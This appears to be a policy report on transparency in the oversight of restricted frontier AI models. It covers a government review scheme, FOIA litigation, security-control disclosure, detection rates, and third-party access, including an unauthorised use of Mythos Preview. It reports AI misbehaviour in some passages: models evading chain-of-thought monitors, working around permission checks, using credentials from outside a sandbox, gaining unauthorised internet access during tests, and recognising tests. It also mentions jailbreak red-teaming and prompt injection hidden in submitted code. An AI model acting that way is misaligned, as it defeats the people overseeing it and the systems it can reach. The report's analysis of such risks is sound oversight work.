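| What will the public learn, and when? | Regular figures and prompt notice of restrictions | No public reporting duty in the order |

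De Mooy proposes a minimum that the government would have to publish. Each year it would release unclassified figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. It would also send Congress an unclassified summary. Whenever a review led to a restriction, the government would promptly tell the public and state the basis for the restriction. Officials could classify specific technical findings, but not the existence, duration or outcome of a review. If they failed to report, they would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and repeated failures would return the scheme to Congress.

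An annual report along these lines might show that officials reviewed nine models in a median of 21 days, cleared seven, attached conditions to one and restricted one. These figures would reveal almost nothing useful to an attacker, but they would show that the review sometimes changes what a developer does, which is impossible to tell at present.

The minimum is less useful for judging who gets access because it counts models, not partners. De Mooy asks for published criteria in her third question, but criteria alone would not show how officials apply them. The annual figures would also need to include the number of organisations that developers proposed for each model and the number that officials approved.

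Publishing even the basic figures would reverse the recent direction of policy. De Mooy notes that days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, to stop publishing its model assessments.

### Public thresholds and secret tests

De Mooy draws on export controls to answer the first question. For decades, she writes, the US government has published unclassified thresholds for sensitive products, such as encryption key length in bits or the performance of computing hardware, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A company could compare its product with the published number and work out its obligations. The law firm briefing *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (Cooley, 2026) similarly contrasts the secret benchmark with the EU AI Act's public criteria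 for classifying systems.

The encryption precedent fits AI models only in part. An engineer chooses the length of an encryption key before the product exists, and anyone who checks it will get the same number. Developers don't choose a model's hacking ability that way but measure it by testing, and the result depends on the set-up. In Anthropic's hacking test, for example, Claude Opus 5.5's success rate depended heavily on the safeguard setting.

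A developer would therefore learn very little from a published capability threshold such as "solves 60% of the tasks" if the tasks were secret. If the government published the tasks as well, developers could train a model to do well on them, or to stay just below the threshold. For encryption, by contrast, officials can publish a meaningful threshold while keeping the method secret.

The amount of computing used in training is a closer equivalent to key length, because a developer can calculate it in advance. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and the previous US federal threshold was 10²⁶. But De Mooy points out that more efficient algorithms let a model trained with less computing become just as capable, and that further training can change what a model does without pushing it over the threshold. For example, GPT-5.4-Cyber is GPT-5.4 with some further training, so a limit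 on total computing would probably treat the two models alike, even though OpenAI restricts one of them much more tightly.

De Mooy would therefore use a public number only to let developers know when to come forward, and tests of dangerous capabilities would follow. The government could also publish a description in words. If it said it was concerned about models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without expert help, developers could predict most of its decisions, though they would argue about borderline cases. The export-control precedent supports publishing at least a description like this.

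These difficulties do not affect the criteria for trusted partners. Officials can say whether they favour hospitals over banks, or whether a foreign company can qualify, without relying on a secret test of a model.

### The freedom-of-information suit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four federal bodies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, subject to exemptions. The group's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) lists the framework's complete text as its first item. The National Cyber Director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the court to order the release of any non-exempt records by the end of that month.

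The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. It still wanted the framework, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for the scheme. It also wanted the terms on which AI companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched in July.

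On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the government's index, the framework is titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", is dated 31 July and is seven pages long. Another seven-page record is a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the document on its legal authority. The remaining 46 pages are the messages about trusted partners. The index lists no terms for GOLD EAGLE. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November.

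To justify withholding the framework, the government cites national security, a 2015 law that protects cyber-threat information shared by companies, and the confidentiality of internal deliberations and advice. The national-security exemption applies only to properly classified material, but an official reportedly described the framework as unclassified in August. The official may have been mistaken, or the administration may have classified the document afterwards. A judge can settle the question by reading the seven pages in private.

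The government also says that it cannot release any part of any record separately. This is plausible for an email consisting mainly of customers' names, but less plausible for the framework, which presumably repeats parts of the published order, such as the 30-day limit.

### How much of the secrecy is justified

Officials have only briefly explained the secrecy. The Daily Signal reported two reasons, national security and the fact that the document was still changing. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, the White House argued that some parts of the evaluation must stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information. The Next Web gives a fuller version of the argument, which is that capable adversaries would learn from a published framework what the reviewers do and do not check.

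There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If a foreign intelligence service knew that reviewers tested a model on web browsers but not on the software that runs power stations, it would know where to look for abilities the review had missed. Published test questions would also lose their value as developers trained on them.

The argument for secrecy is much weaker for the procedure than for the benchmark. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". An adversary gains nothing by learning that a developer can appeal, or that the clock stops when the government asks for more information. The NSA's role and the 30-day limit are already public. If the document keeps changing, the government can publish dated versions.

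It is harder to decide whether to publish the names of trusted partners. A list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model would show criminals whose employees to target for login details, and developers have a legitimate interest in keeping their customer lists from competitors. But OpenAI has named some of the public bodies that use its cyber models, so not every name needs protection.

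The government could publish its criteria and how many partners were proposed and approved in each sector. Protect Democracy's complaint raises the possibility that some partners or countries got access through favouritism. Totals could not show whether that happened, so someone independent would have to read the 28 messages and ask why each name was on the list.

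## Security controls: what can be shown without helping an attacker

Developers have much the same reason as the government for saying little about how they guard a restricted model: a description of the defences might help someone get past them. How good that reason is varies from one control to the next. A restricted deployment depends on seven:

- Identity checks establish that applicants are who they claim to be.
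- Named credentials, such as a login with a security key, tie each request to one person.
- Separation keeps ordinary accounts and other services away from the restricted model and its looser settings.
- Logging records who used the model, when, and for what.
- Misuse detection searches requests and answers for signs of forbidden use.
- Withdrawal of access cuts off a user or a whole organisation.
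- Weight protection keeps anyone from copying the model itself.

Most of these controls rely on one another. If ten analysts at a bank share a login, the log identifies the bank but not the analyst, and the developer can't cut off one analyst without cutting off all ten. Weight protection matters because someone who stole the weights could run the model on their own machines, where none of the other controls would apply.

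### Kerckhoffs's principle and Swire's model

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers. One was that a cipher system must remain secure even if the enemy captures it, as long as the key stays secret. An army can change a key overnight, but it may need months to replace the system. Designers of modern encryption follow this principle by publishing their algorithms so other experts can look for flaws.

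The principle fits login security well. OpenAI can tell everyone which security keys Daybreak users need, because the protection comes from a secret stored inside each key. Misuse detection is different because no short, replaceable secret provides all of a detector's protection. A developer whose detection rules leaked would have to write new rules, which is much harder than issuing a new key.

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), by the American law professor Peter Swire, compares how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Swire starts from two slogans that can't both be right everywhere. Computer security experts say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say loose lips sink ships. If a disclosure mainly helps defenders, as with open-source software, publication makes a system safer. If it mainly helps attackers, as with the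 route of a troop ship, secrecy is better. When a disclosure helps both sides a lot, it makes sense to share it with selected defenders. Some disclosures help neither side, usually because everyone already knows the facts.

Swire argues that secrecy works best against a first attack. It becomes less effective when attackers can easily try many times and learn from each attempt, as they can with firewalls and mass-market software. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a blog post on his draft, highlights his variable L, how much an attacker learns from each attack. It also notes his point that secrecy helps a great deal with surveillance, because a suspect on a tapped line learns nothing about the tap by making another call.

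Swire's model ranks effects only as high or low, so two people can apply it to the same fact and disagree. It is also too crude if "disclosure" means publishing everything. Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, objected that supporters of disclosure do not ask for that. A developer can reveal that a control exists, how it is designed, or its exact settings, and the model gives a different result for each.

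Attackers gain little from learning that a control exists, since most would discover it on their first attempt. In its April system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic even disclosed that one control was missing. The company's detectors monitored Glasswing partners' traffic but did not block anything, so that trusted defenders could use the model freely. An intruder would have noticed this almost at once, but the disclosure helped everyone else understand that safety in those months depended on choosing partners well and responding quickly when a detector flagged something.

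Whether to publish a control's design depends on who can probe the control. Any Fable subscriber can see which requests the screening blocks, so Anthropic would gain little by hiding the screening's general design, and publishing it lets outside researchers point out weaknesses. Only vetted users can probe the looser settings on Mythos. They do so under their own names, and Anthropic can expel them for it. Those settings would stay secret longer, so there is a better case for showing their design only to an auditor.

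The case for secrecy is strongest for exact settings and detection rules, such as the score at which a detector flags a session. These details would help an attacker a lot but would be of no use to a hospital that wants to know whether Mythos is well guarded. Swire found that secrecy suits the military, where defenders can prove who they are and someone has the authority to improve the defences. An auditor bound to secrecy is in a similar position, because the developer knows who the auditor is and can change a faulty setting the same day.

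A developer can also publish how serious a weakness is without revealing the weakness. Anthropic rates jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, on four scales. They measure how much capability an attacker gains, how many kinds of task the jailbreak works on, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily others could find the technique. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 of Fable and Mythos reports that the company had found no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak for Fable. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common rating system, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about the safeguards on its general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra. A common system would let outsiders compare the two companies' results without either company having to publish a technique.

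Companies also keep secrets from competitors, which Swire's follow-up article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats as a motive separate from security. This motive applies to misuse detectors because a good one is worth money to a rival developer. It may justify keeping a design out of a public report, but not withholding it from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement and works for no competitor.

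### What SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports contain

Companies that store other firms' data have faced this problem for years. Their customers want proof that the data is safe, but the proof contains details that could help an attacker. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants addresses this with a set of audit reports called System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports.

| Report | What the auditor examines | Who can read it |
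| --- | --- | --- |
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Whether the company describes its controls fairly and designed them suitably, as of one date | Customers and others with enough knowledge of the service, usually under a confidentiality agreement |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | The same, and whether the controls worked over a period, often six to 12 months | The same readers |
| SOC 3 | The same questions as Type 2 | Anyone |

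A Type 1 report gives evidence of how a control is designed, and a Type 2 report adds evidence of how it operated. Suppose a company's rule is to close an employee's account within a day of their leaving. For Type 1, the auditor reads the rule and checks that the company has a process for carrying it out. For Type 2, the auditor might also check the accounts of 40 people who left that year and find that two still had working accounts a week later. The Type 2 report lists the test and the two exceptions.

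The SOC 3 report contains the auditor's opinion, a statement by the company and a short description of the system, but not the tests or their results. The two late closures would appear only if they were serious enough to change the opinion. The public therefore learns that the auditor was broadly satisfied, without seeing the detailed findings that customers receive.

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer SOC 2 Type 2 reports to business customers. A report covers the services the company includes in its system description and typically deals with staff access, logging, software changes and incident response. Every SOC 2 audit must cover security, while confidentiality, privacy and two other subjects are optional.

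Such a report may not cover the restricted model. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so a report on the year to 31 March would not include it. A later report would probably cover the controls that Mythos shares with Anthropic's other models, such as the logins engineers use to reach the servers. It would cover the vetting of Mythos users, or the permissions that keep Fable subscribers out, only if Anthropic had listed them among its controls. A customer can check this in the system description, but the public version may have too little detail to tell.

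Even a report that included all seven controls would not show how well they stop attacks, because the auditor tests only whether the company did what it said it would do. If the company says staff review every misuse alert within 24 hours, the auditor can sample alerts and check the times. The company could pass that test even if its detector missed nine attacks in ten, as long as staff promptly reviewed the alerts it did raise.

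### RAND's security levels

SOC 2 has no scale for how strong an attacker a company should be able to resist. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), published by the American research institute RAND, provides one for model weights, with five security levels from SL1 to SL5. At SL1, a developer can stop amateurs. At SL2 it can stop professionals who attack whatever looks easy, and at SL3 it can stop crime syndicates and insiders. SL4 is meant to withstand the standard operations of the most capable state hackers, and SL5 is meant to withstand those states' top-priority operations.

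The levels are based on a survey of how someone might steal weights. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's company, the report identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each one. The higher levels have to account for the many things a state agency can do that a criminal gang cannot.

Developers and researchers now use the levels mainly to set targets. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025), for example, recommends higher RAND levels as a model's capabilities become more dangerous. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns the top level into specific requirements for AI data centres. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) adapts the scheme to the know-how behind models, which is harder to protect than weights because an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation.

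Outsiders would learn a lot from a published security level, and it would not show an attacker how the defences are laid out. But the level is a judgement about attacks that may never have happened, so a record of no detected thefts is weak evidence for it. Even if a theft did happen, a capable thief may have left no trace. The level therefore means little unless the developer also states who assigned it, when, and whether that person tried to break in or only read documents.

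It also needs to cover every copy of the weights. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although he expected developers to confine them increasingly to data centres. A data centre built to SL4 would do little to protect weights that were also stored on a laptop. If a model also runs on other companies' clouds, its weights are only as secure as the least secure host.

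Publishing a low security level is riskier than publishing a high one. If one developer announced SL2 and its competitors SL3, a crime syndicate would know which developer to attack first. The developer could instead show its level to a regulator in confidence, with a date for fixing it, and publish the level once the work was done. That would help protect the weights, but the public would not know about the weakness while the danger was greatest. As a compromise, the developer could publish its target level and deadline from the start, and the auditor could report publicly whether it met them.

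### What the Mythos and Astra documents disclose

Both companies describe their safeguards most fully in the documents they publish when they release a model. For OpenAI, these include *Path to Astra* and the *Safety overview* (2026), which came out with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The table classifies some of the main statements. An assertion is a statement with no detail or result that a reader could test. Tests before launch count as design evidence because they show that a control can work, but not that it worked with real users.

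| Source | Statement | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, April | Only carefully vetted partners can use Mythos Preview | Assertion |
| Anthropic, April | Detectors watch for three kinds of use: prohibited, high-risk dual use (mainly risky but sometimes legitimate), and ordinary dual use | Design evidence |
| Anthropic, September | One detector screens all Fable 5.1 traffic, and a second model examines what it flags and helps decide what to block | Design evidence |
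| Anthropic, September | Outside testers got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone | Design evidence |
| Anthropic, September | In use inside Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 worked around safeguards or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses | Operating evidence |
| OpenAI, September | Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Design evidence |
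| OpenAI, September | OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk | Assertion |
| OpenAI, September | OpenAI encrypts saved copies of the weights and isolates its development systems more strictly | Assertion |
| OpenAI, September | OpenAI monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools, for signs that the model is acting without authorisation | Assertion |

Anthropic gives more detail about its tests than OpenAI does in these two posts. One contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a jailbreak that worked across tasks. Anthropic also disclosed that four of the firm's sessions ended in a working exploit, with help from a second, weaker model. Another contractor, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. A third, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker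 to ask 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful answers to two of the borderline ones. Numbers like these help readers judge how hard the testers tried, although Anthropic hired the first two firms and wrote up the results itself.

Almost all of this evidence is about Fable, the public version. It helps show whether outsiders can reach Mythos-level hacking ability through an ordinary account, but not whether Anthropic would notice a vetted user misusing Mythos. Anthropic ran its September hacking tests on Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off, and explained that this reflects what approved cybersecurity users can get. It describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in the summary of the same card, but "no safeguards" in a later passage. The second phrase may refer only to the test set-up, but a reader cannot tell which description fits a vetted customer's account.

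The two versions are easy to confuse. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and two days later it corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. The card's dated change log records the correction. OpenAI also keeps one for its full Astra system card, but not for the help page where it changed the rules for Trusted Access accounts.

One finding in the September card is relevant to vetted users. Compared with Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, Mythos 5.1 somewhat more readily accepts claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. Preventing misuse therefore depends more on vetting and monitoring.

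OpenAI also published a result that makes its own monitoring look less reliable. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI interprets as better behaviour. But OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning, which its monitors read, is less likely to contain incriminating information, and that Astra can sometimes evade those monitors when testers instruct it to. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehaviour that is harder to see. This is probably not the whole explanation, because other OpenAI tests point to better behaviour, but the flag count alone can't show how much of the drop comes from each cause.

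### How to read a detection rate

A detection rate is the share of harmful cases that a detector flags. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's detectors "fully saturate" its test of harmful cybersecurity requests, which means the test has become too easy to reveal any remaining weakness. The detectors may still miss harmful requests unlike those in the test. To judge a detection rate, a reader needs to know who wrote the test examples, how many there were, and whether the developer used similar ones to build the detector.

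OpenAI's 91.5% has the same problem. *Path to Astra* describes the test only as OpenAI's own set of jailbreak evaluations. If most of those jailbreaks were already known to OpenAI, the figure shows that it has fixed old problems, which is useful but is weak evidence about new ones. The figure also covers only the model's own refusals, and OpenAI has further detectors behind them, so the whole system may do better. Anthropic's internal test with an automated attacker is harder to pass by accident, because the attacker can adjust its approach over up to 400 calls to the model. Fable 5.1 did about as well as Fable 5 on that test.

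Even a fair test of a detector is of little use without the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that the detector flags by mistake. The test result also overstates how much misuse is caught if the developer monitors only some sessions. Suppose customers run a million sessions with a model each month, and 200 of them are misuse. The developer monitors 80% of the sessions, and the detector catches 95% of the misuse in those. If misuse is spread evenly, 160 of the 200 misuse sessions are monitored and the detector flags 152 of them, which is 76% of all misuse rather than the advertised 95%.

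The detector also flags some of the roughly 800,000 harmless sessions. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it raises about 8,000 false alarms, so staff have to search about 8,150 flags to find 152 real cases, or one in 54. With a rate of 0.1%, it raises only about 800 false alarms, and about one flag in six is real. The detection rate is 95% in both cases, but the developer with the 1% false-alarm rate needs a far larger team to review the flags.

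Anthropic publishes comparisons of how often its detectors block harmless work. It found Fable 5.1 blocks less defensive coding than Fable 5 but more than Claude Opus 5. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work that seems unrelated to cybersecurity, but gives no rate in either post.

These rates would not carry over to a restricted programme. A request to write a working exploit is unusual enough on a public service to deserve attention, but it is routine for an approved red team, so a detector built to recognise exploit writing would flag much of the team's work. A detection rate for Mythos users would be informative only if it came from a test with both authorised and unauthorised sessions by similar users.

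The share of traffic a developer monitors matters more if misuse is spread unevenly. Suppose that, in the example, half of the 200 bad sessions took place in the unmonitored fifth of the traffic. The detector would then check only 100 of them and flag 95, fewer than half of the total. Developers who publish a detection rate should therefore also publish the share of traffic the detector covers at each level of access.

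The developer should also report what share of sessions it keeps, because some customers have zero data retention. A detector can still catch a plainly harmful request from these customers as it arrives. But Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that effective detection requires stored data, because some misuse becomes visible only when a system compares activity across days and accounts. Also, no one can later search the discarded sessions for misuse that the detector missed.

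OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to monitor traffic without keeping it. OpenAI is testing Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions and sends the company only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards will send alerts to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic will read them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. This should work well for a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee, but it works badly if the customer itself is misusing the model, since the alert goes to the organisation responsible. An auditor would need to know how many alerts customers received and how many they reported to Anthropic.

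## Partners, cloud platforms and contractors

Other organisations run some of the controls on a developer's restricted model. For example, a security analyst at a hospital supplier may reach Mythos through a cloud company's servers, with a login that may come from the supplier's own administrator. Contractors who help the developer build and test the model reach it by other routes. Any of these organisations can let in the wrong person, but outsiders usually hear only about the developer's controls.

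| Link in the chain | Who controls access | Who holds the logs | Who must report a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | It approves organisations and can cut them off | The developer, when customers connect directly | Anthropic notifies customers of data breaches on the terms of each contract |
| Cloud host | It opens the model to accounts on an approved list | Amazon and Google keep the prompts and answers stored on their own platforms | The host's duties to the developer are not public |
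| Partner organisation | It decides which employees get a login | Some customers will keep monitoring data in their own cloud storage | OpenAI requires immediate notice; Anthropic's agreements with Glasswing partners are not public |
| Partner's staff and suppliers | The partner's administrators | Whoever holds the partner's logs | They answer to the partner, under contracts outsiders do not see |
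| Developer's contractors | The developer grants access, but the contractor may run the environment | Not public | Not public |

### What the cloud hosts control

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened it to selected customers in one region, Virginia. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) said that access was limited to an "initial allow-list" and that AWS account teams would contact the organisations on it. Google's announcement, *Claude Mythos Preview* (Gerstenhaber, 2026), offered the model to a "select group of Google Cloud customers". Neither company named the customers or said who had chosen them. AWS described the cautious release as a joint decision with Anthropic, so AWS may have had some say in who got access.

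When several hosts provide access, somebody has to compare their lists, because no host can find a discrepancy between them from its own list alone. Suppose Anthropic has approved 200 organisations, and its records and those of three hosts contain 220 active entries in total. If 15 organisations appear on two lists, there are 205 different organisations, five more than Anthropic approved. The extra five could be harmless, such as subsidiaries listed under another name, or they could be organisations that Anthropic expelled and one host forgot to remove.

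In June, customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models, had to let Amazon send their prompts and the models' answers to Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic kept the data for 30 days, and its staff could review it. For all earlier models, the data had stayed with Amazon. Amazon has since dropped the transfer. AWS's *Data retention* now states that AWS keeps the data for up to 30 days and carries out the human review Anthropic requires, and that Anthropic does not receive the content.

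AWS names only Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 under this rule, but Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies the 30-day requirement to all Mythos-class models. According to the same document, data from Bedrock stays in Amazon's cloud and data from Google's platform stays in Google's. Amazon's customers can also choose a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the stored data. An investigator who knows only that a partner uses Mythos "through Amazon" therefore cannot tell whom to ask for the logs.

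Splitting the logs between companies makes some misuse harder to see. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt until one works. If half went through Amazon and half through Google, each company would have logs of only half the attempts. Anthropic's automated detectors might still connect the two halves, since the company says its enforcement systems apply to all traffic. The contract terms on what an Amazon reviewer must tell Anthropic after finding misuse are not public, and they are among the first an auditor should read.

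The auditor would also have to check the reviewers at both Anthropic and Amazon. Anthropic says that only a small approved group of its staff can read stored conversations, mostly after an automated flag, and that a tamper-proof log records every time they do. These controls protect customers from Anthropic's staff but don't cover Amazon's.

### Partners' customers and the developer's contractors

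In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that security companies would build Mythos 5 into products they sell to their own customers. A hospital using such a product might receive a list of suggested patches but could not ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic argues that the greatest danger comes from direct access, where a malicious user can keep steering the model towards harm.

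The argument is sound as long as the product confines the model to its task. A malicious customer might hide instructions in the code it submits for scanning, and the partner's engineers would have to anticipate that. Anthropic says that it and its partners both have measures against abuse, but doesn't describe which of them does what. Someone assessing such a product needs to know whether Anthropic tested the interface or relied on the partner's assurances, and whether the partner vets its customers.

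Contractors on the developer's side can be riskier than customers, because they may handle a model with its safeguards off. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discussed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had removed the cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do, and a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment gave them internet access. By September, Anthropic had searched about 481 million transcripts and found four such evaluations, all built by that same company (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*).

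An auditor who knew how many test environments came from one supplier would have had a reason to inspect that supplier early. It also matters who keeps the records, because Anthropic could find these cases only because it still had the transcripts.

Newer models may be less likely to exploit weaknesses in a badly built environment. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested its models across more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected a test, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The lower figure is therefore not a good reason to inspect contractors less.

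### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

On 21 April, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The group met in a private Discord channel to gather information about unreleased AI models. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, which relays Bloomberg's report, the group supplied screenshots and gave a live demonstration.

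One person involved reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with what it knew about how Anthropic had set up earlier models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that some of this knowledge came from data that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. If so, a leak at one supplier helped the group exploit a weakness at another.

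Anthropic confirmed much less. It told CBS News (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*) that it was looking into a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It works with a small number of vendors to develop its models, and so far it had found no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. It did not confirm that the access had happened, though the live demonstration makes that hard to doubt. It also did not confirm when the access began, how many people had it or how they got in.

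The statement about its own systems came a day after Bloomberg's report, so it can only have been a preliminary finding. Bloomberg's reporting is the only source for the start date, the claim that the group still had access, and the reassuring claim that the group was merely curious and had not used the model for attacks. A reporter who watches a demonstration cannot establish what the group did during the rest of those two weeks. Complete logs could show this, if the vendor's environment kept them.

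Anthropic appears not to have published the outcome of its investigation, so outsiders still cannot confirm when the access ended or whether anyone else used the same route.

David Lindner, security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. That is a fair worry about Glasswing, but it does not explain this incident, which reportedly happened through one of Anthropic's contractors rather than a partner. Lindner also concluded that China must already have gained access, but the only evidence he offered was that amateurs had done so.

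### What an outsider could have seen beforehand

In April, Anthropic named its launch partners, gave the number of other organisations and listed the cloud platforms they could use. Its description of who was involved did not mention the vendors that helped develop the model. A careful reader would have counted about 50 organisations and worried about those, without knowing to ask about the vendors.

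A public count of contractors with access, grouped by the work they do, would have filled that gap at little risk. It would have shown that another route existed, but not that the route was weak. A statement on whether contractors' staff had to meet the same identity and login requirements as partners' staff would have revealed more about the route's security. If the answer was no, publishing it would have tempted intruders, but a developer that knew it had to publish an answer on launch day would have had a strong reason to fix the problem first.

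Neither disclosure would have revealed the fault directly. Finding it required someone to log in to each environment with an account that had no approval for Mythos and try to open the model. The result of such a test should go to an auditor and stay out of public view until the developer has fixed any faults it reveals. The test also has to take place before launch, because the outsiders reportedly got in on the first day.

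Anthropic could have limited the damage with a second check. If it had compared each day's users with the people it had approved, it might have noticed the group within a day or two. This would not have worked if the group was using the contractor employee's own login, because that name would have been on the approved list. An auditor would then have to look for odd patterns, such as one employee working from several places at once.

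### What Glasswing partners could not share

For the first six weeks of Glasswing, its terms restricted what partners could tell others about the flaws they found. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, objected in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, after learning that partners had signed a non-disclosure agreement that stopped them sharing critical vulnerabilities with other organisations. He argued that a large hospital or utility with access to Mythos should be able to warn smaller ones that run similar software. *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) includes the full letter.

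Anthropic disputed part of this. According to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*, it told Reuters that there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA", and that partners had asked for confidentiality at the outset and signed agreements that included it. Anthropic therefore denied that there was a separate document, but not that the agreements limited what partners could say.

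Partners plausibly asked for protection, since a company that uses Anthropic's model to search its own code for flaws would want Anthropic, and perhaps the other partners, to keep quiet about the results. A promise binding Anthropic and the other partners would have been enough, without requiring the company to stay silent about flaws it finds itself. Gottheimer objected to that requirement.

The restriction was also looser in practice than his letter suggests. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Mozilla announced on 21 April that it had used Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* lists another case, Palo Alto Networks, which disclosed 26 vulnerabilities on 13 May. Organisations with Mythos could evidently announce repairs to their own products. The terms probably mattered more when a partner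 found a flaw in somebody else's software, or one that nobody had fixed. Without the text of the agreements, outsiders cannot tell exactly what partners were allowed to disclose.

Anthropic announced looser terms on 18 May. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, partners may now share findings with security teams elsewhere, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public. They must still follow responsible disclosure norms by giving the software's maker reasonable time to issue a patch and withholding details that would help an attacker. Gottheimer's office credited his letter with the change. American Banker notes that he released the letter on the day of the announcement and that Anthropic had told partners about the change in the days before, so the dates alone do not show what prompted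 the decision.

According to American Banker, JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, so community and regional banks depended on it, and on any unnamed banks in the programme, for warnings about software they all use.

The May change dealt with secrecy about vulnerabilities, where a short delay protects everyone who hasn't installed the patch yet. It did not settle whether partners may say that they take part, or what they may say when the arrangement itself fails. If a partner discovered that a former employee had been using its Mythos login for a month, it might argue that a leaked login is a cyber threat, which it may now report to a regulator or another company. Its lawyers might equally read the permission as covering only flaws the model has found.

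Gottheimer came closest to addressing this problem when he asked OpenAI to let its participants share "misuse risks" as well as vulnerabilities. Keeping an access failure secret is well justified while intruders could still exploit it, which may be a few days. After that, secrecy mainly protects the reputations of the developer and the partner. A one-sentence clause would remove the doubt by allowing any participant to report an access failure to a regulator at once and to speak publicly after it is repaired.

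### OpenAI's terms for participants

OpenAI has published the contract that organisations accept when they join Trusted Access for Cyber. A customer may give access only to its own personnel who have a valid need for it, and only for approved defensive and authorised security work. The approved credentials include the user IDs that OpenAI has accepted, so OpenAI should have a list of individual users, not just companies. The customer is responsible for everything anyone does with those credentials.

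Customers may not pass credentials to third parties, and they need OpenAI's express written consent to share or sell access to the model's capabilities. Each consent extends access to another party, but an outsider who read only the prohibition would conclude that access stops with the customer's employees. OpenAI could publish the number of consents without naming anyone.

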